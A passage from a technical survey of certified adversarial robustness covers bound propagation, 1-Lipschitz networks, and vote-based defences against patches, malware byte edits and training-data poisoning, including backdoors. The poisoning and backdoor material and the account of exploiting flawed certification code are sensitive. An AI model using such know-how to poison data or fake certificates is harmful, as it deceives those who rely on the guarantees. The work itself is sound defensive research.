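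Modern exact verifiers use branch-and-bound. They first compute a quick lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If it is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise they pick a ReLU unit whose state can vary, split the problem into its active and inactive cases, and compute a tighter bound for each. A case needs no further splitting once its bound is positive. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so researchers set a time limit and count an image as uncertified if time runs out. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, allowed 600 seconds per image.

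### Interval and linear bounds

Branch-and-bound depends on the quality of its cheap bounds. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x), and its margin is

0.1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The attacker can choose any x between 0.4 and 0.6. The two units cancel, so the margin is always 0.1 and no attack can succeed.

Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and a highest value for each unit, layer by layer. Both units lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so their difference lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the margin lies between −0.1 and 0.3. Since the lower bound is negative, intervals cannot certify the answer. The difference could equal −0.2 only if the first unit were 0.4 while the second was 0.6, which is impossible because both have the same input. Intervals do not capture such dependencies between units, and in a deep network the resulting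 errors build up from layer to layer.

Linear bound propagation keeps the connection by bounding each unit with linear functions of x instead of fixed numbers. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, ReLU(x) = x. The difference is x − x = 0, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.1 and the answer is certified.

Linear bounds are no longer exact if a unit can switch state. Let x range from −0.2 to 0.6. The ReLU curve now has a kink at 0, and no single line fits it. For a range from l to u with l < 0 < u, the best upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

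u(x − l)/(u − l), which here is 0.75x + 0.15.

A valid lower line is 0.75x. Subtracting the second unit's lower line from the first unit's upper line gives at most 0.15, and by symmetry the difference is at least −0.15. Interval bounds would give −0.6 to 0.6, so the linear bounds are four times tighter, but they still allow a margin as low as −0.05. Branch-and-bound finishes the proof by splitting once, on the sign of x. Both units equal x when x is positive and 0 when x is negative, so their difference is 0 in both cases.

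In a deep network, the calculation starts from the margin and works backwards. At each layer it replaces every ReLU unit with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight in front of it, until the bound is a linear function of the pixel values. The worst input in the box is then easy to find, because each pixel value moves by ε in the direction that lowers the margin. The lower bound is the function's value at the original image minus ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Salman and colleagues show that several well-known verifiers work this way and differ mainly in how they choose the lower line.

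### The convex relaxation barrier

Better lines tighten the bound only up to a limit. The tightest convex region around a ReLU curve with a kink is a triangle, bounded by the upper line and the curve itself. Salman and colleagues studied the best bound a method can get by replacing each nonlinear unit separately with its tightest convex region. They proved that a large class of verifiers, including some that work quite differently, can't do better.

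For example, in the two-unit network with x between −0.2 and 0.6, the triangles allow the first unit to be 0 and the second to be 0.15 when x = 0. The true difference between the units is always 0, but no method in the class can rule out a difference of −0.15, so none can certify the margin of 0.1.

Salman and colleagues then measured how much existing verifiers could improve before reaching the limit. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The certified radii were only slightly larger than those from an existing, much faster method. The smallest changes that an attack found were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radii. Weak attacks could explain some of this gap, but the best bounds also fell well short of the exact answers where a solver could compute them.

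The barrier applies only to methods that relax each unit on its own, using the weighted sum that enters it. A year later, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) reported a way around it using a tighter relaxation of single units. A fast verifier based on this relaxation surpassed the strongest possible method within the barrier. The tighter relaxation would not help with the two-unit network, where each unit has only one input and the triangle is already the tightest region. A proof for that network must consider the two units together or split them into cases, as branch-and-bound does.

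### Training a network that is easy to bound

The tightness of the bounds also depends on the network, so another option is to train a network for which they are tight. Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss over the box around each image, but computing that loss is as hard as computing an exact certificate. Adversarial training instead uses the highest loss an attack finds, which is never higher than the true worst loss, while certified training uses propagated bounds to compute an upper bound on it.

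Adversarial training produces networks that resist attacks but are extremely hard to verify. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained such a network on CIFAR-10. It classified 72.4% of images correctly under a strong set of attacks that shifted every pixel value by up to 2 levels out of 255. An exact verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds could not certify any of the first ten images.

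The loosest bounds are the best to train with. De Palma attributes this to the interval loss being relatively smooth. Tighter relaxations make the loss jump as the weights change, so it is harder to minimise. Training on intervals also changes the network until its interval bounds are tight. In the two-unit network, the cancelling pair widens the interval without affecting the output, so training would shrink both weights. Real networks may need some of this cancellation to classify well, and training on intervals alone gives low ordinary accuracy.

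Recent methods therefore mix the two losses, for example as

(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from intervals).

The best α can be very small. Melis and colleagues tried values between 0.0005 and 0.05 on a reduced version of ImageNet. As α decreased, ordinary accuracy kept rising, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. The mixed loss is not an upper bound on the worst case, but the certificates still hold because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

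Both papers from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network learns to imitate. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features, while Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains it to match the teacher's class probabilities on attacked images. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, from Melis and colleagues' comparison. MTL-IBP is the mixed loss above without a teacher, and SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network for the ℓ∞ distance.

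| Method | Ordinary accuracy, 2 levels | Certified, 2 levels | Ordinary accuracy, 8 levels | Certified, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.5 | 56.0 | 48.5 | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 35.4 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 | 56.9 | 54.8 | 40.4 |

At 2 levels, mixing the losses raised certified accuracy by about eight percentage points. At 8 levels, certified accuracy has hardly changed since networks were trained on intervals alone. AD-CERT leads CC-Dist there by 0.3 points, and the CC-Dist figure comes from a single training run. Over six runs, De Palma found a mean of 35.05%, with a margin of error of half a point, so differences this small are weak evidence of which method is better.

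At 8 levels, the loss now comes mainly from training a network that can be verified, rather than from the verifier. Attacks left 36.7% of AD-CERT's answers correct, and 35.8% were certified, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.9 points. AD-CERT's ordinary accuracy was about 20 points below its teacher's 73.6%. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited against changes of this size.

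SortNet does better at 8 levels because its design suits the ℓ∞ distance. A simple example is a unit that returns ‖x − w‖∞ + b, the ℓ∞ distance from its input x to a learned point w, plus a constant b. If no coordinate of x moves by more than ε, the output can't change by more than ε either. Li lists this design among robust architectures in *Certified Trustworthiness in the era of Large Language Models*. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) increased SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.8% by adding generated images to its training data.

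For small changes to small images, bound propagation has no clear advantage over smoothing. Carlini and colleagues' smoothed classifier certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which covers a shift of 2.3 levels in every colour value. This matches AD-CERT's result at 2 levels, although the smoothed classifier used far more training data. Bound propagation has a clearer advantage for larger changes. Networks trained with noise certified only 10.2% of images at radius 1.5, which covers a shift of 6.9 levels.

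Larger images remain difficult for both. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma certified 14.1% against shifts of a single level, with an ordinary accuracy of 28.6%. Computation is one obstacle, because the running time of such verifiers usually grows quadratically with the number of units and layers, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025).

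### Networks that never magnify a change

Bound propagation has to compute new bounds for every input. A 1-Lipschitz network has one bound that holds for all of them. It relies on the fact that Lipschitz constants multiply when functions are chained. For a layer f followed by a layer g, applying the definition twice gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ Lip(g) · ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ Lip(g) · Lip(f) · ‖x − y‖,

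where Lip denotes a layer's Lipschitz constant. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, however deep it is.

For an ordinary network, this product is usually a very loose bound. Orthogonal weight matrices solve the problem for the linear layers. A matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, and then

‖Wv‖² = vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv = ‖v‖²

for every vector v. The layer acts like a rotation or a reflection and leaves every length unchanged. Any chain of such layers has a constant of exactly 1, which is also the product of the individual constants. Small weights would satisfy the 1-Lipschitz condition too, but they would shrink the differences between classes. Ten layers that each halve a difference leave about a thousandth of it.

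ReLU units are 1-Lipschitz, but they turn all negative inputs into zero, which erases the differences between those inputs. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort their values in pairs, turning (2, 5) into (5, 2), for example. Sorting only reorders the values, so the vector keeps its length. Brau and colleagues report a theorem that suitably constrained networks that sort this way, with a single output, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, at least for the ℓ∞ distance.

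With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the certified ℓ2 radius is the margin M divided by √2. A large margin alone guarantees little. Brau and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of 0.24 for the same image.

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot increase its margins just by scaling up its scores, so training has to move the class boundaries away from the images. One suitable loss is

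max(0, √2 · ε − M),

where M is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. The loss is zero once the image is certified at radius ε. For ε = 0.5 the target margin is 0.71, so an image with a margin of 0.5 contributes a loss of 0.21. Another method, GloRo, adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 · ε. An image is certified exactly when this class does not win, and the network can then learn with an ordinary classification loss. Later losses reduce the reward for margins that are already large enough, so that training concentrates on the remaining images.

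Aiming for larger margins usually lowers ordinary accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, an earlier network called AOL certified 49.0% of images at radius 108/255, or 0.42, with an ordinary accuracy of 71.6%. A LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters (adjustable weights) certified only 43.3% at that radius, but its ordinary accuracy was 85.0% and it certified more images than AOL at the smaller radii.

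### Keeping the weights orthogonal

An ordinary training step can break the condition WᵀW = I, so every 1-Lipschitz design needs a way to enforce it. Brau and colleagues distinguish three such methods.

- **A penalty** adds a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss. This is simple, but the weights end up only approximately orthogonal, so the network's constant may be slightly above 1.
- **A parameterisation** trains a free matrix θ and computes W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential. For a 2 by 2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains a single number t and its negative, and W is a rotation by the angle t. Training can change θ in any way without breaking the condition, but it has to evaluate the formula at every step.
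- **A modified optimiser** starts with an orthogonal W and multiplies it at each step by another orthogonal matrix, W ← W · exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so W always satisfies the condition.

Convolutions, the standard layers for images, compute each output pixel from a small neighbourhood of input pixels, using the same weights everywhere. Many parameterisations can handle them only after a Fourier transform, which adds computation to every run of the network.

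### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, released in January 2026, uses a modified optimiser and no convolutions. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt models with up to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier systems had at most 32 million.

Computing a matrix exponential at every step would be too slow for networks of this size. But large networks train with small steps, so A is small and a few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are accurate enough. The remaining errors slowly make W less orthogonal, so after each pass through the training data the optimiser replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

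Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel (one grid of values), with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if exactly one of its weights is non-zero and that weight is 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the values, possibly changing their sign. Instead of convolutions, LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels one position up, down, left or right to combine information from neighbouring positions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

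The table gives the ImageNet results, in per cent, from Hu and colleagues' comparison. They trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius, so no single model achieves all the figures in a LipNeXt row.

| Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy, radius 1 model | Certified at 1 | Ordinary accuracy, radius 36/255 model | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 14.2 | 45.6 | 35.0 |
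| BRONet, with generated images | 86 million | – | – | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 40.2 | 21.1 | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 41.2 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is eight percentage points higher than LiResNet's, and its ordinary accuracy is more than double. At radius 36/255, or 0.14, LipNeXt certifies only half a point more than a much smaller BRONet, although only BRONet had the benefit of generated training images.

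Larger models still seem to help. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes, widening the layers from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening the network from 32 to 128 blocks raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

### How 1-Lipschitz networks compare with smoothing

On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than LipNeXt at the same ℓ2 radius. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies 22.4% of images, Carlini and colleagues certify 54.3%, and Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 64%, though they tested only 100 images. Carlini and colleagues certify 71.1% at radius 0.5, and those certificates also cover every smaller radius, so they certify at least 71.1% at radius 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a noise-based method that certifies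 32.7% of images at radius 1.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 72.3%.

Differences in training data account for part of the gap. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model and a classifier that others had already trained, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet. But Cohen and colleagues' 2019 network was also trained only on ImageNet, with noise added, and its smoothed version certified 37% at radius 1. Extra data therefore can't be the only reason LipNeXt is behind.

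On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are much closer. Without extra data, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt certified 58.8% of images at radius 0.28, with an ordinary accuracy of 85.0%. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) lists 61.0% at radius 0.25 for Cohen and colleagues' method, with an ordinary accuracy of 75.0%. Adding generated images raised LipNeXt's certified share to 68.0%, and doubling the model's size raised it to 68.6%.

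The same paper suggests that generated images help because they are easier to classify than real ones on average, so training can focus on moving the network's boundaries away from them. Training on generated images alone gave worse results. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that more data eventually helps 1-Lipschitz networks less unless the networks also grow. It also points out that one popular set of a million generated images was filtered with a model trained on 940 million images, so results that use it depend on much more data than CIFAR-10 contains.

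Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. A deterministic proof removes this chance, but it still assumes exact arithmetic. Brau and colleagues warn that LipNeXt uses low-precision numbers in training, so whether its Lipschitz constant is valid depends on rounding errors throughout the process. They also describe flaws in the published code for GloRo. The code estimates a layer's constant by approaching the true value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Researchers exploited flaws in that code to build a network for which it certified 98.4% of MNIST images at radius 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that distance.

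Speed is the strongest argument for 1-Lipschitz networks. Massena and colleagues used them to segment street scenes, assigning a class to every pixel. Certifying a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image took less than 0.1 seconds, and the method was about 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates.

They also showed how to certify all the pixels together. Each pixel's margin gives it a radius, but a single attack of limited size has to change all the pixels it targets. Since the network is 1-Lipschitz, an attack of length ε can change the classes of a set of pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to at most ε². If the three least robust pixels have radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, an attack of length 0.3 can change at most two pixels, because 0.01 + 0.04 is below 0.09 but 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 is above it. Sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squares therefore gives a guaranteed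 minimum accuracy for the whole image.

### Why attention does not fit

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models and many image classifiers, are hard to make 1-Lipschitz because of their attention layers. An attention layer takes a list of vectors, each representing a token, such as a piece of text or a patch of an image. For each token, it computes a weighted average of all the tokens' values. To get the weights, it takes dot products between tokens and applies softmax, which converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1.

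The input therefore affects both the values in the average and the weights. Consider three tokens that are single numbers, s, R and −R, and set all the layer's learned weights to 1. For the first token, the layer returns an average of the three numbers with weights proportional to e^(s·s), e^(s·R) and e^(−s·R). At s = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. A slight increase in s moves weight from −R to R, and the slope of the output with respect to s is

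(2R² + 1)/3.

The slope is 67 for R = 10 and about 6,700 for R = 100. It grows without limit as R increases, so the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Keeping the tokens small would limit the slope, and transformers already have normalisation layers that rescale each token. The standard normalisation layer also needs replacing, though, because it divides by the spread of a token's values and can magnify a change enormously when that spread is close to zero.

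Some proposed attention layers do have a finite constant. One replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens, but its bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. Another, LipsFormer, uses a scaled cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two tokens. It also replaces the normalisation layers and the shortcuts between layers. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They considered these designs better suited to stabilising training than to certification. LipNeXt borrows some ideas from transformer-era image networks, but it uses shifts instead of attention.

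Smoothing avoids the problem, since its base classifier can be an unmodified transformer.

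## When can counting votes replace smoothness?

Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds are of little use against a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker can completely change the few pixels it covers. Changing a 5 by 5 pixel patch of a CIFAR-10 image can move the image an ℓ2 distance of up to √75, or about 8.7, while smoothing with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 1.91. A different proof works for large changes confined to one place, and it needs neither noise nor a bound on slope.

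The idea is to split the input or the training data into parts and make a separate decision from each part. An attacker who can reach only a few parts can change only the decisions that depend on them. Suppose 50 models, each trained on its own part of the data, vote 35 to 15 for class A. Each vote that the attacker turns takes one from A and can give one to the rival, so the lead of 20 shrinks by two. After nine turned votes the result is 26 to 24 and A still wins. A tenth makes it 25 to 25, and the answer then depends on the rule for ties. In general, A is safe if

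n_A − n_B > 2r,

where n_A and n_B are the votes for A and its strongest rival, and r is the number of votes the attacker can reach. The proof assumes the worst about all r votes, so the size of the change within a part makes no difference. Certificates for text with randomly masked words, and for language models that read retrieved documents separately, rest on the same arithmetic.

### Patches on images

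A patch attacker chooses any m by m square of pixels in the image and fills it with anything. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) has the base classifier vote on one vertical band of the image at a time, with the rest blanked out. There is one band for each starting column, and a patch overlaps m + s − 1 bands of width s. With bands 4 pixels wide on a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a 5 by 5 patch reaches 8 of the 32 votes. A vote of 25 to 7 is safe because the attacker can reduce it only to 17 to 15.

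An earlier method for ℓ0 changes kept randomly scattered pixels instead of a band or block. In an image of 8 by 8 pixels with a 3 by 3 patch, four scattered pixels include an attacked one 46% of the time, while a 2 by 2 block touches the patch in only 25% of its positions. Blocks and bands also have so few positions that the classifier can vote on all of them, which makes the certificate deterministic. On CIFAR-10, this takes 32 runs of the network instead of at least 10,000, and counting every band instead of sampling them raised certified accuracy from 50.4% to 57.4%.

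In their final test, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 5 by 5 patches, with an ordinary accuracy of 83.8%. An earlier defence based on interval bounds had certified 30.3%. On ImageNet they certified 13.9% against patches of 42 by 42 pixels.

Decisions based on larger parts are better, but a patch can hit larger parts more easily. The table shows this for square blocks on MNIST, where each image has 784 block positions and the patch is again 5 by 5. The accuracies are from Levine and Feizi, and the patch can affect (m + s − 1)² votes.

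| Block width | Votes within reach | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 49 | 9.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 64 | 87.3% | 38.1% |
| 8 | 144 | 96.0% | 44.0% |
| 12 | 256 | 98.1% | 30.4% |
| 15 | 361 | 98.9% | 8.9% |

Blocks 3 pixels wide show too little of a digit for the classifier to do better than chance. With blocks 15 pixels wide, the classifier is nearly always right, but its prediction can be certified only if the winning digit leads by about 722 votes out of 784.

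Counting votes cannot certify a prediction against a faint change to every pixel. Such a change could alter every vote, so no lead is large enough to guarantee the result.

### Hiding the patch

A narrow band of a photograph often doesn't show enough to identify the object. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides one region and shows the classifier everything else. For a 32-by-32-pixel patch on a 224-by-224-pixel image, its formula gives 36 overlapping 64-by-64-pixel masks. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask covers it completely.

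A majority vote would be useless here, because the attacker might influence the other 35 answers. PatchCleanser looks for agreement instead.

1. It classifies the image under each mask. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. Otherwise it takes each minority answer in turn, leaves that answer's mask in place and adds each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all the new answers agree, it returns the minority answer.
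3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

An image earns a certificate if the classifier labels the clean version correctly under every pair of masks, which takes 666 runs. To see why this is enough, let M be a mask that covers the patch. Under M no attacked pixel is visible, so the answer is right and stays right under any second mask. The 36 answers in step 1 therefore cannot agree on a wrong class. A wrong minority answer cannot pass step 2, because adding M as the second mask brings back the right answer and breaks the agreement. If the right answer is in the minority, M passes step 2 and PatchCleanser returns it. (Erase-and-check, a defence for language models, also relies on one of many reduced inputs being free of the attack.)

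With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. Its accuracy on unattacked images was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network. In the same comparison, Levine and Feizi's method certified 14.0%.

PatchCleanser's masks are designed for a maximum patch size set in advance, and the proof doesn't cover larger patches. Band voting doesn't require a maximum, since the same votes give a certificate for any m. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy also falls when the patch can take more shapes. On 500 ImageNet images, it fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when Xiang and colleagues allowed any rectangle covering up to 1% of the pixels instead of only a square.

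The classifier must also label masked images correctly. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of German traffic sign images with the two ordinary networks tested in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). Training the networks on masked signs raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) replace the two rounds with one, in which exactly k masks cover each possible patch. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than its square, and they report up to 13.4% more certified accuracy than PatchCleanser. But their decision rule seems to leave a gap. When the answers disagree, it returns a class that appears exactly k times. Suppose k = 4 and the image shows a stop sign. The four masks that cover the patch give "stop".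 If the patch leaves one other answer as "stop" and changes four to "yield" and the rest to "speed limit", "stop" has five votes and "yield" is the only class with exactly four, so the rule returns "yield". A guarantee against every patch would have to rule out such a split.

Certified detection is an easier goal because a detector guarantees only that a patch cannot change the answer without raising an alarm. An attacker can still force it to give no answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports a detector whose certified accuracy was 0.5 to 5.8 points below its ordinary accuracy on three datasets, for patches of 2% to 2.4% of the pixels.

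These certificates are computed from a clean image, but a deployed system may receive one that is already patched. *MRCert* (2026) therefore also measures how often patched images can be certified.

### Poisoned training data

Someone who can tamper with the training data can make a model misclassify a chosen input without altering that input. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k parts, trains a model on each and takes a vote. For each test input, it certifies that the answer will stay the same under up to a certain number of changes to the training set.

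Counting votes works only if a change to one part of the training data cannot spread to other parts. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each example to a part based on its content, using the sum of an image's pixel values, so each insertion or deletion affects exactly one part. If they used the example's position in a list, a single insertion could move every later example to a different part. They also sort the examples and fix the random seed, because otherwise retraining on the same data could change a model's vote without any attack.

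With a vote of 35 to 15, nine insertions or deletions cannot change the answer. Editing an example counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may put the new version in another, so the guarantee holds for only four edited examples.

Label changes are easier to defend against because the attacker cannot alter the images. Levine and Feizi assign the images to parts without using their labels, so a changed label affects only one vote. Every model can also use features learned from all the unlabelled images, and needs its own part only for the labels. The table gives Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 results. The median is the largest number of changes for which at least half of the test images are both correctly classified and certified.

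| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy, any change | Median insertions or deletions | Accuracy, labels only | Median label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, so large certificates need many parts. Without shared features, a model trained on 50 images is too weak to benefit from the larger number of parts. On MNIST, where digits are much easier to learn, 3,000 parts of 20 images each gave a median certificate of 509 insertions or deletions.

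*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, in which a pattern in the test input triggers behaviour planted during training. This holds only if the pattern has no effect on a model trained on clean data. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the method to graphs by putting each edge or label in exactly one part.

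*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if learning a task takes at least n clean examples, no defence with N training examples can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

That constant can still improve, because the vote count assumes that one changed label is enough to flip a model's vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many label changes each model can withstand, then use these numbers to find the fewest changes that could alter the overall result. If every model in the 35-to-15 vote needed three changes, forcing a tie would take 30 changes instead of 10. On CIFAR-10, the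 median number of label changes their method certified with 10 parts was up to 26.5% higher than the plain count's with 1,000 parts. They can calculate the exact numbers efficiently only for infinitely wide networks, which are equivalent to a simpler kind of model. For networks of ordinary width, they use looser bounds.

### Smoothing over the training labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, had already certified predictions against label changes by adding noise. They treat training and prediction together as one function of the training labels, flip each label with probability q, and take a vote among the resulting models. Changing a few labels barely alters the distribution of noisy label lists, so the overlap argument applies as it does to noisy images. With two classes and a top-class probability p,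 their simplest bound certifies r label changes if

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · log(q/(1 − q))).

Sampling gives very small certificates here. With q = 0.12, even 100,000 unanimous votes would certify only two changes, and each vote would require training a new model. Certifying 100 changes would need a losing share below about 10⁻¹³². (A tighter bound certifies about twice as many changes for the same p.)

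Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier on fixed features. Its score is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can limit the losing share with a Chernoff bound, which caps the probability that a sum of independent random terms falls far from its average. The certificate is deterministic, like the vote count, but the method requires a linear classifier, while partition voting allows any model whose training is deterministic.

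On CIFAR-10, smoothing certified half of the test images against 175 label changes, compared with 392 for partition voting. Both used linear classifiers on features from the same self-supervised learning method, so the gap probably comes mostly from the voting method. Smoothing trains every model on some wrong labels, whereas partition voting trains each model on fewer labels but does not change them.

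### Malware in byte windows

Some malware detectors read a program file as raw bytes, and attackers fool them by adding or overwriting bytes that the program doesn't use. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cuts the first 2 MB of a file into windows, classifies each window separately and takes a vote. In its threat model, the attacker controls one continuous stretch of p bytes, which touches at most ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 windows of w bytes each (⌈ ⌉ means rounding up).

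With 24 windows of about 85 KB, altering a 200 KB stretch can change up to four votes. Certification therefore requires a lead of more than eight votes, so the winning class needs at least 17 of the 24. For changes of this size, Saha and colleagues report certified accuracies between 37% and 64%, depending on the number of windows.

More windows again mean larger certificates but less accurate decisions. Going from 4 windows to 24 raised overall certified accuracy from 12.2% to 53.97%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 98.18% to 90.24%. With four windows, changing a few bytes across a window boundary can turn a vote of 4 to 0 into a tie, so four windows can never give the lead that the stated condition requires. The 12.2% must therefore come from a looser condition.

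The count is valid when the attacker overwrites bytes or adds them at the end. Bytes inserted in the middle shift everything after them, which can change every later window. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) therefore treats insertion as a separate kind of attack with its own certificates.

Attackers can also rewrite instructions throughout a program's file without changing what the program does, and the vote count gives no guarantee against this. In Saha and colleagues' tests, an attack that moved instructions around fooled the undefended detector 89.5% of the time and the voting detectors between 1% and 42%. An attack designed to spread its changes across as many windows as possible might fool the voting detectors more often.

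## What replaces Gaussian noise when the input is text?

Adding Gaussian noise to a word is meaningless because a word is not a quantity. Computers store text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. If "cat" is entry 3,797, there is no entry 3,797.4, and entry 3,798 may be "treaty". *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about computer files, where adding a small decimal number to a byte gives something that isn't a byte. Smoothing for text therefore usually hides, deletes or replaces whole words at random.

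Words have no natural distance either. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares "I am happy" with "I am sad", which are equivalent for a classifier of sentence structure but opposites for a classifier of sentiment. Most certificates for text count the changed words, which treats every substitution as equally small. That can be a mistake, because one word can reverse the correct answer, as in Huang and colleagues' example of "He likes cat" and "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier labels the first sentence correctly, a certificate for one changed word guarantees that it mislabels the second.

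### The worst case for discrete noise

The worst-case argument behind the Gaussian radius needs only two distributions of noisy copies, one for the original input and one for the altered input, and neither has to be Gaussian. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses this to obtain certificates for discrete noise. As before, an imaginary opponent designs the worst base classifier that still gives class A a share pA of the vote at the original input.

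For each possible noisy text, we can divide the probability that the noise produces it from the original text by the probability that the noise produces it from the altered text. This ratio varies continuously with Gaussian noise, but with discrete noise many noisy texts have the same ratio, so we can treat them as a group.

1. Group the noisy texts by their ratio and sort the groups from the highest ratio to the lowest.
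2. Assign whole groups to class A, in that order, until their total probability under the original reaches pA. The last group may have to be split.
3. Add up the probability of everything assigned to A under the altered text. If the total is above one half, A still wins.

Let group i have probability Pᵢ under the original and Qᵢ under the altered text, and suppose the vote runs out in group k. Then A's smallest possible share is

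Q₁ + … + Qₖ₋₁ + (pA − P₁ − … − Pₖ₋₁) · Qₖ/Pₖ.

For example, with a vocabulary of five words, the noise might keep each word with probability 0.4 and turn it into each of the other four with probability 0.15. Suppose an attacker replaces "good" with "awful". The unchanged words are equally likely to survive in both texts, so they cancel out of the ratio, leaving only the changed position.

| Word at the changed position | Probability, original | Probability, altered | Ratio |
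|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.67 |
| One of the three other words | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 |
| "awful" | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.375 |

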